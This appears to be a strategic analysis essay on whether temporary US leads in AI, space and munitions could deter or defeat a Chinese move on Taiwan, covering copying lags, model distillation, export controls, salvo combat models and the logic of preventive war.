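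The Pentagon's actions suggest it was worried. It moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East, and a shortage of interceptors reportedly led Trump to call off a major attack in July, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026).

Waltz and CSIS disagree less than it seems, because Waltz was talking about the war with Iran. Cancian and Park also think the United States has enough missiles for that war, and they see the danger in a later one. Jones's CSIS report cites an article saying that some administration officials doubted America could fully carry out its plans to defend Taiwan in the near term. In November, *Munition Inventories* (Park 2026) still described a few types of munition as "critically short", although others were in good shape. Restoring the most depleted stocks to their prewar levels will take about three years or more.

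The war did little to shrink the US stock of missiles best suited to sinking an invasion fleet, though that stock was already small. According to CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*, American forces used few or no LRASMs or other long-range anti-ship missiles against Iran.

It did far more harm to the defence of American bases. If crews fired two Patriots at each incoming ballistic missile, about 800 Patriots would be enough for 400 missiles, fewer than Iran launched in the first four days of the war. THAAD, ship-based interceptors and Japan's own Patriots would help. But China has about 550 DF-26s and many shorter-range missiles that can reach Okinawa.

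### What the result says about a qualitative edge

Those who think AI and space can offset China's advantage can point to the lopsided air war. In the first days, American forces wrecked enough of Iran's air defences to switch from JASSM cruise missiles, which cost $2.6 million each, to guided bombs that carry the same 1,000-pound payload for less than $100,000. Interceptors stopped most of what Iran fired. By July, CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* judged that Iranian attacks had extensively damaged bases without reducing American operations.

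The gap between the cost of a drone and the cost of stopping it was smaller than the prices of a Shahed drone and a Patriot missile suggest. Cancian and Park found that American forces seldom fired Patriots at drones and instead used guns, helicopters and air-to-air missiles, although some of those missiles cost $1 million each.

The war is much weaker evidence for an edge based on AI. The United States also had stealth aircraft, precision weapons and experienced crews, and would have expected to dominate Iran's skies without Maven. Scharre credits the result to traditional airpower.

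The attackers also began with surprise and killed Iran's leader, but they could not stop Iran from retaliating. In May the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that Iran still had thousands of missiles and attack drones, according to Fox News. Iran's government remained in power. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Iran's industrial base is small compared with America's, yet fighting Iran used up perhaps half the American stock of some interceptors.

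Weapons that fail to make a government give in might still stop a landing. Trump wanted Iran's leaders to accept a deal, and they could refuse however many buildings they lost. An invasion of Taiwan would fail if enough of the transport ships sank, even if Beijing wanted to continue.

### How a war with China would differ

American forces could not expect to switch to cheap bombs so quickly against China, whose air defences are much stronger than Iran's. Even if each hit a different target, the roughly 2,100 Tomahawks and JASSMs fired in the first campaign hit only about a sixth of the 13,000 targets. Shorter-range weapons hit most of the rest. Using one of these long-range missiles on each of 333 targets a day would have exhausted the prewar stock of about 6,000 in 18 days.

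China also has many more missiles than Iran and factories that could replace them faster. American attacks on launchers and stockpiles probably explain much of the early fall in Iranian fire. A similar result against China would require heavy strikes on the mainland of a nuclear-armed country, which a president might refuse to order. Killing China's leader on the first day would also be far more dangerous.

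The Iran war tested satellites only in favourable conditions. American missiles used GPS to hit their targets precisely, but Iran had nothing like China's ability to attack satellites. Iran also did much of its damage at air bases whose locations it already knew, whereas China has hundreds of satellites to help it find moving ships and aircraft.

But a Chinese invasion would give American forces better targets than Iran did. Ships in the Taiwan Strait cannot hide in tunnels, and the military's AI is better suited to tracking moving objects. American forces would need to find and sink perhaps a few hundred ships, rather than hit 13,000 targets, and the Iran war did not use up the anti-ship missiles for that job.

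That advantage would largely disappear if China chose a blockade. Iran has kept the Strait of Hormuz dangerous for months with missiles, drones and mines, despite American control of the air. Iran has not closed the strait completely, and U.S. Central Command says it has guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Persian Gulf. Taiwan could use similar weapons against an invasion fleet, but China could use them against the ships that bring Taiwan its fuel, and China would have far more of them than Iran does.

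## How long an edge lasts once China copies it

Iran could not build its own Maven or Starlink during a war. China has the engineers, factories and money to copy much of what the United States invents, and can do so in peacetime. Two delays determine whether an American edge would last long enough to matter.

The copying lag is the time between one side demonstrating a capability and the other side being able to reproduce it. The fielding time is how long a military takes to go from a working technique to having it in use across its forces. America's edge begins when its own forces are using the capability and ends when China's are, so

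usable window = copying lag + China's fielding time − America's fielding time

Suppose an American company develops a new AI technique and a Chinese company reproduces it three months later. If the PLA then needs 12 months to field it and American forces need 24 from the time it was invented, the window is 3 + 12 − 24, or minus nine months, meaning the PLA has the technique in use nine months before American forces do. Now suppose a new jet engine takes China eight years to copy, and both militaries take equally long to field it. The fielding times cancel out, so the window is eight years.

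The formula leaves out some ways to change the window. China could train operators and buy computers before its copy was ready. It could also end the edge without copying anything by finding a countermeasure, such as a better decoy. Secrecy can lengthen the window, because China can't copy a weapon it doesn't know about. The F-117 stealth aircraft was in service for about five years before the Pentagon acknowledged it in 1988.

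### How far behind Chinese AI models are

Chinese companies release many of their best AI models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. The leading American companies mostly keep their models closed and let customers use them over the internet. The gap between the two groups is a rough guide to the copying lag in AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the best open model. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and a closed model had first matched its score 93 days earlier.

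The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot released the model on 4 November. It grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. If new ones came out every 120 days, each 64 days behind at release, the gap would average 124 days, or about four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports an average of four months for the first part of 2026.

Epoch AI found in October that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found a gap of four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025. A model that far behind can still do damage. GLM-5.3 worked out how to attack six versions of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users.

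China may not lag more in hacking than in general ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that in hacking, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched an American model from four months earlier. In general ability, it matched only one from six months earlier.

These figures may understate the gap, because developers can tune their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Raschka notes that American companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, though Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. But in the first example above, even a ten-month copying lag would give a window of minus two months.

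There is much less evidence on how long militaries take to field AI. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a 2026 report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, notes that documented cases of Chinese government bodies adopting AI models cluster in 2025 and 2026. The Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to the best American models with R1 in January 2025. According to Scharre, the Pentagon has made language models available to three million staff, and more than a million have used them. Neither the Chinese cases nor the Pentagon's usage shows how soon a fleet or an air wing could rely on AI in combat.

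### How distillation works

Chinese companies keep the gap short partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It has four steps:

1. The copier prepares a large number of tasks, such as coding problems.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and records the answers, along with the reasoning if it can get it.
3. It throws out the bad answers.
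4. It trains its own model, called the student, to produce answers like the ones that are left.

Distillation needs only a model's answers, so it works on closed models too. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites a 2023 Stanford project that spent about $600 getting a small model to follow instructions much as a more expensive one did. But the researchers started with a Meta model that had cost about $82,000 to train. Distillation makes the last part of training cheap, but the copier still needs chips for the rest.

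American companies try to keep Chinese developers from using their models, but the developers get in through "transfer stations", middlemen who resell access and hide who is using it. In September 2026, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. It calls distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement", and alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot had promised Kimi K3's weights for the end of July, so the copying would have taken less than eight weeks.

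Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported in February that three Chinese companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. SCSP reports that by June the total had reached nearly 45 million exchanges and 49,000 accounts, including those Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

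Anthropic produced these counts and has a commercial interest in the subject. The counts also don't show how much the Chinese models gained. SCSP warns that a shrinking gap does not prove that distillation shrank it, because Chinese engineers have made advances of their own. American companies could lengthen the copying lag by blocking distillation if it accounts for most of China's progress, but blocking it would achieve little if Chinese researchers would have caught up anyway. Nobody outside the Chinese companies can yet say which is closer to the truth.

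### Why hardware is harder to copy

Advanced weapons usually take far longer to copy. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) attributes this to the weapons' complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 on 5.6 million.

Each part of an aircraft can interfere with others. An aircraft with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts, which is about 45,000 pairs for 300 parts and 45 billion for 300,000. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the ones that do. In a jet engine, an error of a tenth of a millimetre can matter.

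Much of the knowledge needed to get this right is tacit, meaning that people learned it from experience and never wrote it down. It is spread across thousands of designers, engineers and skilled workers. A spy who steals the blueprints may therefore get an out-of-date design, with no explanation of how to make the materials or fit the parts together. In the interview *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority* (Gady, 2019), the Gillis said that China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, but that its most advanced engines were still exploding in ground tests.

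The Gillis mainly compared battleships with stealth fighters. Britain's *Dreadnought*, the first modern battleship, entered service in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service three years later. America's F-22 entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in 2017, a gap four times as long, even though the internet, foreign investment and a huge spying effort helped China. The Gillis also doubted that the J-20 was the F-22's equal.

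Their article is seven years old, and China has since started building J-20s with its own engines instead of Russian ones. China has also sometimes been first. Trimble writes in *Has China Caught Up To U.S. Fighter Engine Technology?* that since 2015 China has fielded an air-to-air missile with a longer range than the best from the American company Raytheon, and beaten the United States to a manoeuvring hypersonic weapon.

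China may not need to copy an American weapon that it can destroy cheaply. Gady put this objection to the Gillis, comparing a $13 billion aircraft carrier with anti-ship missiles that cost around $1 million or less. They replied that China was also building carriers, fighters and submarines, so it evidently did not think missiles were enough. That reply is good if China wants to operate around the world, but much weaker for a war over Taiwan, where China might only need to keep American carriers away.

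Reusable rockets fit the pattern the Gillis describe. SpaceX first landed an orbital booster in December 2015, in full view of its competitors, and China first recovered one in July 2026. China therefore lagged by about ten and a half years, though part of that may reflect how late it began trying in earnest. SpaceX had a satellite network ready for use in Ukraine just over six years after its first landing. If China takes as long after its first recovery, it will have a comparable network in late 2032.

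The hardware lag could shrink if AI agents learn to do the work that now depends on experienced engineers, because they could help China copy engines as well as help America design them. American know-how can also fade if a factory stops building, because experienced workers retire without training anyone to replace them.

### How long earlier leads lasted

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945. Soviet spies had stolen the design, but the Soviet Union still took until August 1949 to test its own. Matching the American arsenal took about two decades more. In 1960, the United States still had roughly ten times as many warheads, and the Soviet arsenal did not become as powerful until around the early 1970s.

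The US lead in precision weapons lasted a little over 20 years, if it began with the 1991 war against Iraq and ended by 2014, when Robert Work worried about the precision missiles that China and Russia had built. The lead in stealth lasted longer, since the US F-117 entered service in 1983, 34 years before China's J-20.

These long leads may overstate how well the United States can hold an edge, because its rivals were poor or in trouble. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and China then had a small economy and an outdated air force. China now manufactures more than the United States, so it should be able to copy faster than it did in the 1990s.

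Most countries at war have had no such lead. Scharre cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who found that opponents' technology in land wars between 1956 and 1992 was on average less than three years apart. This doesn't mean that a lead disappears within three years, because many of those countries bought weapons from the same few suppliers. Land wars also leave out most of the fighting at sea and in space that would matter around Taiwan. Biddle's result is better evidence that armies usually have to win with skill, since their weapons are so similar.

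### No lasting advantage

Scharre argues that cheap drones and AI spread around the world faster than a military can absorb them. The drones use commercial parts that any country can buy, and civilian companies develop the leading AI models and sell access to them. The United States may invent a new use of AI, but China will have models that can do the same within a few months. Scharre concludes that the advantage depends on which military adopts a tool first.

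A country that invents a weapon can fall behind the countries that adopt it later. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier and had some of the world's most advanced aircraft technology. But the government put the Royal Air Force in charge of aircraft at sea, and by the Second World War British naval aviation had fallen behind that of Japan and the United States.

Scharre's case is strong for drones and language models but weaker for submarines and rockets, where China has taken decades to catch up or still hasn't. He also calls the present state of AI competition "essentially technological parity", which plays down a six-month gap in hacking. An intelligence agency could break into a great many networks in that time.

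A stronger claim is that China will copy American inventions and then build more of them. This would suit its military, which spends most of its technical effort on absorbing inventions from elsewhere, according to MITRE's *Arming the Eagle Outpacing the Dragon* (2022). Suppose that the United States has a weapon in use for a window of W months before China does. If it builds r<sub>US</sub> a month throughout and China then builds r<sub>China</sub>, China's total catches up after another

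W × r<sub>US</sub> / (r<sub>China</sub> − r<sub>US</sub>) months.

If China builds three times as fast as the United States, it catches up in half the length of the window once it starts building. The United States therefore has the larger stock for 12 years if the window is eight years, and for nine months if the window is six months. If China builds ten times as fast, a six-month window keeps the United States ahead for less than seven months. If the window is negative, China starts first and also builds faster, so the United States is never ahead.

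The stronger claim fits small drones best, because China already makes far more of them than the United States. It currently fits AI badly, because anyone with a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing, but each running copy needs chips, and the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. Rockets are in between, because SpaceX flies far more of them than China does, but China has begun to recover its own.

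### Chip export controls

Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that train and run AI models, and of the machines that make them. Its position is strongest in the machines, because the Netherlands, under American pressure, will not sell China the extreme ultraviolet equipment that makes the most advanced chips. But Chinese factories have kept improving with older equipment.

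The controls have lengthened the copying lag less than their supporters hoped. Elbaum points out that on one popular ranking of language models, the American lead fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent in 2026. Distillation is one way around the controls, since a company that trains its model on another model's answers needs less computing power.

Chip export controls may do more to lengthen the time China takes to field a capability. A military that wants thousands of AI agents searching for software flaws needs enough chips to run them all at once. Scharre, who supports tighter controls, compares computing power today with manufacturing capacity in the industrial age. The controls do little to limit drones, which use small chips that even Russia can smuggle in.

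Cheaper models could also weaken this effect. At advertised prices, one of AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model did not get as far into the network, and a low price does not prove that a model needs few chips. But if Chinese models can do the same work with a fraction of the computing power, a sevenfold lead in chips is a smaller advantage than it seems.

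American policy has also wavered. In January 2026 the Trump administration approved sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, although none had arrived by April. CNAS reports that in November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access, through which Chinese companies can use chips without importing them. The value of controls in a war around 2030 depends on whether Washington keeps them and how soon China can make good chips in quantity, neither of which is known yet.

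### Withholding the strongest models

Chinese companies cannot distil a model they cannot access. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability, and OpenAI has limited some tools to verified security experts. Scharre thinks such measures might stretch a three-month lead to 18 months. In the first example, the window would then be six months (18 + 12 − 24) instead of minus nine.

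Elbaum proposes a version for the Pentagon, which would station staff inside AI companies to spot breakthroughs before release and then get exclusive use of the new model for a time. If exclusive use lasted six months and China needed another three after the public release, the lag would be nine months. The window would still be minus three months unless the Pentagon also adopted the model faster.

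Companies have strong reasons not to wait 18 months. Selling access pays for the next model, and a rival may release something similar first. Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with added safeguards, only two months after restricting Mythos. If the agencies' advisory is right, Moonshot was soon training on Fable 5.

The American agencies recommend that companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers to make the data less useful. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that companies may be able to stop direct copying fairly easily. It is harder to stop a Chinese company from buying other people's conversations with a model.

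Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June that open models had already come too close for withholding to matter. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in April that the best hacking abilities of the time would be openly available within 12 to 18 months. By mid-October, GLM-5.3 had reached the level of the best closed models of about March or April, so Clark's estimate may be too long. But AISI warned in the summer that the way open models had caught up before did not show whether they would match the big jump that Mythos represented.

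Withholding a model would work best if no American competitor could match it and the government could put it to use within weeks. It also depends on Chinese researchers being unable to develop a comparable model on their own and on nobody stealing the weights, since theft would give China the model without distillation.

### A lead that compounds

A few months could become decisive if AI greatly speeds up AI research. The leading company would use its best model to build a better one, use that to build the next, and pull away from its rivals. The gap in ability depends on both the copying lag and the speed of progress:

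ratio of abilities = 2<sup>lag / doubling time</sup>

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the length of the tasks closed models can complete doubled every 5.5 months, and that open models were about 4.4 months behind. Closed models could therefore do tasks about 1.74 times as long. If the lag stayed the same, that ratio would rise to 4 with a doubling time of 2.2 months and to 16 with a doubling time of 1.1 months.

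The leader pulls further ahead only if the doubling time keeps shrinking or the lag grows. If both stay constant, the ratio between leader and follower stays constant too, however short the doubling time is, because the follower makes the same progress 4.4 months later. America's larger stock of chips might lengthen the lag, since researchers need computing power to test ideas. Keeping the best research models secret might also lengthen it.

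So far the measurements show no such divergence. In Mozilla's figures, the length of tasks that open models can complete doubled every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, although a company that relied on distillation could not use it to overtake the model it was copying. On Epoch AI's index, the gap between American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then rose to nine by November 2025. In a later comparison that SCSP cites, the gap was five points.

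Past trends cannot rule out a sharp change once AI does most of the research, but that has not fully happened yet, so this reply depends almost entirely on unknown facts. Slow adoption is another problem for it, because a military that takes two years to field software would not be using the runaway model. Supporters can answer that a superintelligent model would speed up adoption too, but testing weapons and training crews would still take some time.

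### A series of short leads

Even if no single lead lasts, the United States might stay ahead by moving on to the next capability before China has copied the last one. Something like this already happens in the AI market. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible. Mozilla notes that the gap resets with every release.

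Suppose that a useful new AI capability appears every six months, and that China takes three months to copy each one and another 12 to field it. If American forces need 24 months to field each capability, China will have it nine months before they do, and America will never get ahead. If American forces could field each one in a month, they would have it 14 months before China did, and would always have at least two capabilities that China's forces lacked. Whether a series of new capabilities keeps America ahead therefore depends mostly on how quickly the Pentagon fields them, which it can start improving without waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

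After Defense Secretary Robert Gates made armoured vehicles a priority in 2007, to protect troops from roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Pentagon fielded 10,000 in about a year and a half. That was quick, but the military had let years of the war pass before acting, and 18 months is too slow when each lead lasts six months. Updating software on equipment that units already have could be much faster, but a new capability that needed new sensors or missiles would again depend on factories.

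Short leads are also more useful for some jobs than for others. A better hacking model might let the United States gain access to Chinese networks and keep it after China had a similar model. Better targeting software would help only in battles fought before China caught up, and if China were planning an invasion, it would choose the date. If American leads came and went, China could wait to attack until the United States had no lead, provided it could tell when that was.

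## Whether a temporary edge must allow a first strike

A country can fire the first shot of a battle without having started the war. Much of the argument over whether a temporary American lead must allow a first strike depends on that difference. If China can wait for the lead to pass, a sceptic may conclude that it is useful only to a United States willing to attack while it lasts.

### Pre-emption, prevention and firing first

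A country launches a pre-emptive strike when it believes an enemy is about to attack. It starts a preventive war when it expects to be weaker later, even though no attack is coming. The usual example of pre-emption is Israel's attack on Egypt's air force in June 1967, although historians dispute how close Egypt was to attacking. Japan had a strong preventive motive in 1941 because an American oil embargo was weakening it. Karl Mueller of RAND notes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that pre-emptive war may be legal, while preventive war usually is not.

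Shooting first in a war that has already begun is different from both pre-emptive and preventive attack. If Chinese troops were crossing the Taiwan Strait and an American submarine sank one of their transports, the United States might have fired the first shot between the two countries, but it would be joining a war that China had started. Jones's plan in the CSIS report depends on such attacks within hours or days. Hitting the same ships while they loaded in Chinese ports would be pre-emptive, and if the loading turned out to be an exercise, the United States would have started a war by mistake. Bombing Chinese data centres in peacetime to stop China from catching up in AI would be preventive.

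### The argument in four steps

The sceptic's case runs like this:

1. America's edge in AI and space is temporary.
2. An edge matters only if it changes the outcome of a war.
3. China can put off a war until it has caught up.
4. The edge therefore matters only if the United States starts the war while it lasts.

The sceptic can fairly call the American edge in AI models temporary, since that lead is a matter of months. The objection is weaker for submarines and rockets, where a lead may last many years. The claims that an edge matters only in war and that China can simply wait are also less convincing. But the sceptic is right that some advantages are of little use to the side that is attacked first.

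### Ships that fire in salvos

Lanchester's equations assume steady fire, but warships launch missiles in bursts. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who taught operations research, worked out a simple model of such battles, which Hughes (1995), in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, used to compare ship designs. The defenders stop some of the missiles in a salvo, and the rest do damage:

ships lost = (attackers × shots − defenders × interceptions) ÷ hits needed to disable a ship

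"Shots" are the accurate missiles each ship fires in one salvo, and "interceptions" are the incoming missiles each ship can stop. An answer below zero means no ship is hit, and losses are capped at the number of ships in the fleet.

Suppose 10 American ships face 15 Chinese ones. Each ship can fire four missiles and stop two, and two hits disable it. If the Americans fire first, they launch 40 missiles, the Chinese stop 30, and the other 10 disable five ships. The 10 surviving Chinese ships then fire 40 missiles. The Americans stop 20, and the other 20 disable all 10 of their ships, so without an edge, the Americans lose even if they fire first.

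The table shows what happens if each American ship can fire six missiles, or stop six, while the Chinese ships stay the same.

| American edge | If the United States fires first | If China fires first |
|---|---|---|
| None | China loses 5 ships, then destroys the American fleet | The United States loses all 10 ships |
| Six shots per ship | China loses all 15 ships | The United States loses all 10 ships |
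| Six interceptions per ship | China loses 5 ships, and its reply does no damage | The United States loses no ships and can fire back |

The extra shots are decisive only if a fleet fires first and don't help it if it fires second, while the extra interceptions help in either case. After surviving China's first salvo, the Americans could disable five ships, stop another salvo, and then disable the remaining ten. Each American ship would need ten interceptors and eight anti-ship missiles to do this, so this edge would still depend on full magazines.

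Hiding ships can protect them much as interception does. If decoys and jamming left only 20 of the 60 Chinese missiles accurately aimed, the original American fleet could stop all 20. AI that directs decoys, or a jammer that blinds a Chinese satellite, could therefore protect ships without improving their weapons. The deception and cyber resilience that Burdette and colleagues recommend do not require an American first strike either.

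Defence alone would not save Taiwan, however. If both fleets had six interceptions per ship, neither could hurt the other, and Chinese warships could escort an invasion across the strait. To stop a landing, the United States needs weapons that can sink ships and will survive a Chinese attack.

The outcome depends heavily on how many American ships survive. If all ten do, with six missiles each, they could destroy the Chinese fleet. Eight survivors could disable nine Chinese ships. Five survivors would fire 30 missiles, and the Chinese would stop all of them.

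In another chapter of the volume on AGI, the political scientist James Fearon argues that the United States can protect its conventional missiles the way nuclear powers protect their warheads, by putting them on submarines, bombers and mobile launchers that are hard to find. He and Andrew Lim argued for a conventional "second strike" in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. Submarines at sea are the best existing example because China has trouble finding them. Truck-mounted missiles on Taiwan and nearby islands could serve the same purpose closer to shore.

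The salvo model is a poor tool for predicting an actual battle. If each Chinese ship could stop three missiles instead of two, the American first salvo with six shots per ship would disable only seven or eight ships instead of all 15. *Effects of lethality on naval combat models* (Armstrong 2004) quotes Hughes's own warning that results are "very parameter dependent". Armstrong's *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat* adds chance to the calculation and finds that the average number of survivors can be a highly misleading guide to the likely outcome. A president would therefore have good reason to distrust a plan for a surprise attack that worked on paper, particularly one that needed every missile to perform as expected.

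An offensive edge can also become dangerous for both countries if China copies it. If China matched the six shots per ship, whichever fleet fired first would destroy the other, so each side would have a reason to shoot early in a crisis, even if neither wanted a war. An American planner choosing between two temporary advantages should consider what the balance will look like once China has both.

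### What an edge can do without an American attack

An edge can deter an invasion during the years when one is most likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a Chinese invasion is 5 percent a year without the edge and 2 percent with it. Over five years, the edge would lower the chance of an invasion from about 23 percent to about 10 percent without the United States striking first.

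The sceptic can reply that China would only postpone the attack. The value of the edge would then depend on which side used the delay better. The United States has agreements to expand production of Patriots and Tomahawks into the early 2030s, and Taiwan is waiting for billions of dollars' worth of weapons. If Beijing waited for an American AI lead to expire, it might face many more missiles. But China would also have more stealth fighters, satellites and drones by then. A delay helps the United States only if Congress pays for the missiles, which a lead in AI does not guarantee.

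China may not be free to choose the date, either. A declaration of independence in Taipei or a collision at sea could start a crisis while the United States still led. Chinese leaders would also have to know when that lead had ended. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. That uncertainty might make Beijing cautious, or it might lead Beijing to underestimate the American advantage and attack.

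An advantage can deter China only if China knows about it, but demonstrating a new weapon gives Chinese engineers something to copy. The Pentagon would have to show enough of the weapon to worry Chinese planners without showing them how to build or defeat it.

A lead can also force an opponent to spend money. Fearon suggests that Russian worries about American missile defence contributed to the development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence could stop. Russia had to pay for the new weapon, but this did not make Americans safer. Forcing a rival to spend works best when its response is expensive and gains it little, as when it moves command posts underground. China can afford more of these responses than the Soviet Union could, so the United States should not expect to exhaust it this way.

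The United States would also need to invest in AI and space even if it never gained a lead. In the salvo example, if only the Chinese ships had six interceptions, the American fleet could not disable any of them, even by firing first. Keeping pace would prevent that. The sceptic compares a temporary American edge with no edge on either side, but the alternative may well be a Chinese edge.

### The atomic monopoly

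The period from 1945 to 1949 is the hardest case for the view that an unused edge is valuable. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it knew the monopoly would end. It did not attack the Soviet Union, and it got little of what it wanted from Moscow, which tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin.

Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and the talks failed. A temporary monopoly is hard to bargain with because the other side expects to have its own bomb soon.

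Some Americans wanted to use the atomic monopoly while it lasted. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) reports that airpower theorists saw a great advantage in attacking first because no complete defence against bombers existed. One general said, "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit." President Truman publicly rejected preventive war, and in September 1950 the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College for advocating it in a newspaper interview.

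The monopoly also gave the United States only a limited advantage, because it had fielded too few bombs. It had only about 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a military committee reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, whose army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. By June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft to carry them, but the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb ten months earlier.

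The historian Marc Trachtenberg studied what American officials did next in "A 'Wasting Asset'", an article named for the idea that the nuclear lead was losing value every year. *Making Grand Strategy* (Trachtenberg, 1999) returns to NSC-68, the secret strategy paper of April 1950. It shows that the goal of NSC-68 was to push Soviet power back through a "policy of calculated and gradual coercion", although most people remember it as a plan to contain the Soviet Union. The drafters wanted a military lead so large that Moscow would retreat without a fight.

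That policy needed forces the United States did not yet have. The build-up began in late 1950 and took two years to transform the military balance, and by then Truman was about to leave office. Eisenhower's administration cut spending, and by the end of 1954 it had settled for defending the existing division of Europe. Paul Nitze, who had drafted most of NSC-68, complained that America was turning into "a sort of hedge-hog", which nobody would want to attack but which would cause little worry to anyone farther away.

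This history supports the sceptic if an edge is meant to make a rival give something up. The United States had an enormous advantage, wouldn't start a war to use it, and failed to push the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe. The history also shows that officials who expect a lead to fade may want to take greater risks while they have it.

But a defensive force can keep Taiwan out of China's hands, and the United States does not need China to retreat from anything there. The United States kept Western Europe out of Soviet hands without a war throughout the years of its nuclear lead, though nobody can prove how much the bombs contributed. Trachtenberg thinks very few people today would regret that the United States never adopted the riskier policy.

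### Shifting power and the decision to fight

War is costly, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War", Fearon examined why they might fail. Delaney summarises Fearon's two main answers in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*. States have private information about their strength and resolve and have reasons to misrepresent it, and they may be unable to commit to a bargain.

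A shift in power creates a problem of commitment. China could promise not to exploit its strength after it caught up, but no court or police force could hold it to that promise. A simplified version of the reasoning shows when the United States would gain by fighting early. Suppose that a dispute is worth 100 to each country, that a settlement divides it according to each side's chance of winning a war, and that a war would cost the United States c. Then fighting now is better than settling later only if

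100 × (p<sub>now</sub> − p<sub>later</sub>) > c

Here p is the American chance of winning, in percent, and c is the damage from the war, on a scale where everything at stake is worth 100. If waiting would lower p from 70 to 50, a war now is worthwhile only if c is below 20. The calculation leaves out the benefits of peace in the meantime, which make waiting more attractive. In a war that might destroy American cities, c could be far above 100, and then no loss of advantage could justify starting it.

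The political scientist Jack Levy argued in a 1987 article, "Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War", that a state that expects to decline has a motive for preventive war. Whether it acts depends on how far and how fast it expects to fall, how likely it thinks a later war is, and whether it can win now. It can also respond by building weapons or finding allies. An American president facing a shrinking AI lead would have all of these options.

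Nuclear weapons also limit what a president could gain, short of war, from a conventional lead. Fearon, in his chapter on AGI, compares conflicts between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid if it cares more about the outcome. Many analysts believe Beijing cares more about Taiwan than Washington does, so American superiority in drones or satellites would not ensure that Beijing backed down.

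### China's reasons to move first

The same reasoning could lead China to strike before the United States gains an edge. If Chinese leaders expected a new American system to ruin their chances of taking Taiwan, they might invade before it was ready. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies this reasoning to superintelligence. Supporters of a race assume that the first country to build it will gain a decisive military advantage. If Chinese leaders believe that too, they have reason to attack American AI projects before they succeed.

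Katzke and Futerman see only three ways a country seeking such an advantage could avoid being attacked. Its rivals could fail to understand what was at stake, the project could stay secret, or the rivals could believe that they might win the race. The United States cannot count on China to misunderstand the stakes, and it can hardly hide data centres that use as much electricity as a city. A close race gives China less reason to attack, but it also makes an American win less certain.

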